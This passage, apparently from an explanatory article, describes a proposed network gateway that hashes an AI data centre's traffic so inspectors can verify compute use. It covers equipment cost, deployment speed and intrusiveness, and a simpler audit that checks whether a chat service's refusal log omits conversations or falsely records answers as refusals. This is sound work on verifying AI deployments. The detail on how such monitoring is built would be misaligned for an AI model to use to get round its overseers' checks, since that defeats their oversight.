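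| Power sensors | No estimate | Electrical measurements | The operator, for an honest recording of permitted work |
| Chips that sign reports | No estimate, but some existing chips may need replacing | All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip | Chip makers, their suppliers and every party that relies on the reports |

Cankaya's first estimate is that the tap equipment would cost only $885,000, even with 100 times as much traffic as a 200,000-GPU data centre should need for its chat service. This excludes the hard drives, the replay facility and the guards. The drives alone would cost many times more than the taps, even for a cluster half that size.

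The gateway would also be quicker to introduce than new chips, because it works with existing ones. Cankaya wants a system that takes weeks or months to deploy, whereas new AI hardware takes years to reach data centres.

But the gateway is highly intrusive in other ways. The operator has to send all its traffic through it, admit inspectors and store users' conversations. If a chat company rents its computers, the cloud provider also has to agree, and the gateway would also hash the traffic of other customers who share the cables. States that sign a treaty could impose these conditions on their companies, but a regulator investigating one chatbot might struggle to justify them.

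An auditor who only wants to check a log of refusals could use a simpler version. The gateway would hash the chat service's traffic after the safety filter. The auditor would pick some of the hashes, have the operator reveal the matching conversations, and check that each one appears in the log with the right outcome. Nobody would have to rerun the model, so rounding differences would not matter. The auditor could find out whether the operator had left conversations out of its log or recorded answers as refusals, but not which model had produced the answers.
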